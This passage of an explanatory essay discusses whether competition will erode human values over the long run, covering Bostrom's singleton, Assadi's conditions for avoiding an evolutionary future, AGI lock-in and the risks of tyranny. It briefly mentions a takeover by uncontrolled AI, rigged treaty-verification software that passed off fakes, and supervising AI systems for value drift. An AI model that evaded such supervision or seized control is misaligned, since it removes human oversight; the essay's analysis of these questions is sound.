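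A less ambitious country would lose its share of wealth more slowly. If it used the 0.1% tax to preserve a 1% eudaemonic minority, it would still hold about 49% of the combined wealth after a thousand years and 40% after ten thousand. A country whose people postponed all their pleasures, as Shulman and Christiano suggest, wouldn't fall behind at all. Bostrom's argument therefore applies most strongly to people who want lives worth living during the competition as well as after it.

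Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government and a dictatorship, but also a very powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a moral code that almost everyone follows and enforces. A singleton might enforce a few basic rules and otherwise leave people alone. It could also allow experiments, because it would keep the power to step in if one turned out badly.

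But a singleton's own citizens could also undermine it. As Hanson has argued, if a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who are good at influencing the government. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to prevent internal changes that could overturn its constitution, perhaps by setting separate tax codes for different kinds of agent and banning the most dangerous kinds.

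Enforcing the rules across a galaxy would be harder. Bostrom suggests giving all settlers a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to create only successors who share that desire. Checks would get stricter as technology improved, so the chance of defection would approach zero. That chance would have to fall very fast. If each colony founds ten more and one new colony in a million defects, the sixth generation will have a million new colonies and about one defector, though loyal neighbours might contain it. A singleton could also delay settling space until its checks were good enough, which would be safe as long as no aliens got there first.

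Bostrom considers one way that eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone setting out to build a singleton. If a general war over resources broke out, many mixed coalitions of eudaemonic agents and fitness maximisers would probably compete for allies, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the winning coalition. Human allies can break their promises after a victory, but more advanced agents might be able to scan one another's minds and bind themselves to an alliance permanently, which would make the survivors safe.

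This exception assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. It also ends in a singleton, since a permanent alliance with no rivals is one. Bostrom therefore argues that creating a singleton directly would be better, because it would avoid the war.

### World government, agreement or defence

Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage. The first two overlap with Bostrom's singleton. A defensive advantage is an alternative to a singleton because it would let powers with different values coexist without controlling one another.

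Assadi follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a government as a body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though history seems to be moving towards a world government, since small bands gave way to cities, empires and then a connected world economy. A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have governed for only a thousandth of a billion-year future.

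States might gradually hand over power to international bodies. These bodies now mostly offer rewards or withhold help, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it withholds aid from countries it judges to be pursuing nuclear weapons in breach of a treaty. A new ideology could also unite people unexpectedly. Someone in the year 600 predicting which empire would rule the Middle East might have considered the Persians and the Byzantines and missed the rise of Islam.

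The other route is conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But Britain's output rose about seventeenfold relative to everyone else's, and the same rise would take a country from 15% to only about 75%. Reaching 95% would require a rise of more than a hundredfold. Even a large lead might not be enough if the other countries had nuclear weapons.

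Agreement without a world government sometimes works on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, and each boat moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cut their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

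Agreements between states often fail because each side has private information. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and the first has a 60% chance of winning. War is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any division that gives the first between 50 and 70. But if both exaggerate their strength, they may not find such a division. The first country might also use its new land to grow stronger and then demand the rest.

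Assadi discusses several technologies that might help. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader was, and cryptography might let a state prove a claim about its weapons without revealing anything else. Countries could leave large deposits with a third party and lose them if they broke a treaty. They might also build robots together to enforce the treaty.

One risk of shared machines is that someone could secretly rig them. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote software for checking that objects were real nuclear weapons. As the rules required, it looked honest to expert judges but secretly let a country pass off fakes and get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by sharing their code, but Assadi replies that these systems may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

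Greater wealth might make agreement easier, since rich people usually gain less from each extra dollar they could seize. Assadi cautions that this describes present human psychology and may not last. Selection could undermine it, because a growing economy tends to favour agents for whom extra resources stay useful. Agreements also work best against negative-sum competition, which everyone wants to end. The fishers of Alanya could refuse a licence to a newcomer who wanted to catch everything, but nobody can yet refuse entry to a new kind of agent.

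People with a strong defensive advantage could ignore their competitors. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers took over most good land on the continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach the most remote islands, so foragers there kept their way of life. Advantages like this have usually ended when someone found a way around them. But if technology stopped improving while defence was ahead, the advantage might last indefinitely.

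If defenders had an advantage over attackers, groups that were willing to wait could compete until they were safe and then pursue what they valued. But this advantage would also protect tyrants and fanatics, and preserve whatever division of resources existed when it began.

### How likely are all three to fail?

Assadi uses these conditions to calculate a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. Let W, C and D mean that there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage. Then

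P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(W) × P(C, given W) × P(D, given W and C).

Assadi gives no estimates of his own, so these are invented:

| No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defensive advantage, given both | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | 33.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

Someone who gives all three failures the same probability has to put it below about 22% to get a minimum under 1%. Assadi aims to show that dismissing an evolutionary future takes this kind of confidence. The figures also have to be conditional, because if countries never form a world government, the reason may be that they are bad at cooperating, which makes other forms of coordination less likely too.

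The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three safeguards are missing. If the chance in that case is only 60%, the 12.5% falls to 7.5%. Christiano's argument gives some reason to doubt that it is inevitable, because patient planners with different values might keep their shares without any safeguard. But the true probability could be higher than the minimum, since a world government might collapse or do nothing about competition. A 20% chance that extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI comes first would lower the 12.5% to 10%.

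None of these is the probability of a catastrophe, because an evolutionary future could be good. They also don't measure how much people could reduce the risk. Assadi defines tractability as the risk if nobody tries to reduce it, minus the risk after the best effort people could reasonably make. If that effort would lower the risk from 12.5% to 12%, the tractability is half a percentage point.

He suspects it is low. People who worry about value erosion usually think that competition shapes history more than decisions do, so they should also doubt that their own decisions will stop it. This is a good reason to be modest about what decisions can achieve in ordinary times, but it is weaker if there will be a period when people can make lasting decisions, which Stone Age foragers never had.

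### Could such an order last?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that such a period may be coming. They consider a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They call a feature of the future locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain. Society can keep changing after lock-in, as long as the range of likely outcomes stays narrow.

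Past governments give little reason to expect such permanence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other countries destroyed it. Other regimes have changed because their leaders died, their own soldiers turned against them, or new technology favoured different values. Finnveden and colleagues argue that these causes could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies, machines need not age, and loyal AI systems could replace soldiers who might rebel. Once people had discovered every important technology, no new ones could destabilise the government.

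They admit that it's unclear how much ageing matters. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, apparently because most dictators lose power for other reasons first.

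An order also has to preserve its purpose. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new problems. An AGI-run institution could store whole minds that understood the original purpose, then start fresh copies and ask them. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. Newer systems could do the daily work while unchanged copies supervised them.

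Learning might still change the systems' values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several fresh copies of a system the same facts in different orders and comparing their judgments. If some argument kept changing the copies' values, a very cautious institution could forbid its systems from hearing it. It could even stop all progress in philosophy and technology, which would make almost any values stable, including mistaken ones. But a civilisation that stopped too early might never be able to leave Earth.

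Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, setting aside aliens, who could already be more powerful when we met them. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. Both claims are about what is possible if someone builds an institution to maintain that stability, most of the world's economic and military powers support it, and people learn to build AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal.

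The order could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a government that secures itself for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% chance of failing in the first ten years, and that chance halves in each later period, it has an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. If the chance of failure stays at 10% per period, the government still has a 12% chance of lasting ten million years, because the periods keep doubling and it has to survive only twenty of them. But if the risk is 1% every year, its chance of lasting even a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000.

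So the prediction depends on whether the risk of failure falls as a government gets older, and no government has lasted long enough to show whether it does. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, the writer called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", although he had relied on lock-in for a larger argument about this century. Finnveden and colleagues answer the objection in much more detail, but nobody has built the institutions they describe.

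### What would control cost?

The most serious drawback is the risk of tyranny. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state might be much more stable than earlier ones. Its elites would have no freer or richer country to compare it with. It could also stagnate without falling behind, and stagnation might make it safer, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid change that threatens the regime". The lack of outside rivals that lets a singleton protect music and friendship would make a tyranny just as secure.

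MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be cruel or narcissistic. A dictator wouldn't have to defend his moral views against critics, so he might never improve them. He might also be able to design citizens who liked his rule, and then he wouldn't need to spy on them. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

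An attempt at control needs a higher chance of success if failure could bring tyranny. When unrestrained competition would be 10% as good as successful control, the attempt needs more than a 10% chance of success if failure would leave nothing of value. It needs more than a 40% chance if failure would bring a tyranny half as bad as success is good.

Hanson's case against global control includes a slower danger he calls rot. As Assadi summarises it, organisms age, and firms, legal systems and software also seem to get worse over time. When a firm declines, its rivals can take its customers, but nobody could replace a declining world government. Carlsmith similarly worries about what he calls the vices of guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and get worse at their own work.

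Restoring an AI from an old copy could reverse some decay, because the copy would be as capable as when it was saved. But it would also lack any knowledge gained since then, so an institution that kept restoring old copies might preserve its values and still handle new problems badly. If the whole system collapsed, competition would return and might erode the values the system had protected.

Control could also prevent new kinds of agent from existing. Carlsmith lists possible bans on creating locusts, along with limits on reproduction, space settlement, technical progress and military power. He compares these to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Some of the minds that these rules prevented might have had better lives or values than ours. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might also have to stop people from leaving for uninhabited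 parts of space, so anyone who disliked its rules would have nowhere to go.

People might also choose the wrong rules and make them permanent. Rules that preserved the dominant values of 1750 could have protected slavery forever. MacAskill notes that moral progress may depend on children not inheriting all their parents' views. If parents could choose their children's values, even a free society might lose this source of progress.

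Finnveden and colleagues suggest a political order that resists all changes except those made through approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection, so that people could still correct mistakes. But if voters' values eroded anyway, they could vote to remove the protections, and an order that ignored those votes would also stop people from correcting mistakes. Its founders would have to decide how far to trust people whose values differ from their own.

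Waiting has some value because people can still build a permanent order later, but may be unable to undo a bad one. How much is lost by waiting depends on the speed of competition. At the growth rates in the tax example, eudaemonic agents who start with half of all wealth would hold about 40% after a century without a tax. That is a real loss, but perhaps worth accepting for a much better plan. If the number of uploads could double every day, a delay of a few weeks might be too long.

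Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least against locust-like values, despite the risks. He is more hopeful that ordinary agreements will prevent most negative-sum competition. One listener suggested allowing all values except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only those values were dangerous, but he thinks people still need to check the other ways good values might lose.

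Locusts may also be hard to define. An agent that gathers resources for a good purpose could slowly come to want them for their own sake, and Carlsmith thinks competition would favour each step of that change. Someone would have to decide which step to outlaw, and enforce the law wherever an agent might take that step. Unless defence was strong enough to make a few locusts harmless, enforcing a ban on locusts alone might take almost as much power as enforcing the broader controls that Hanson fears.
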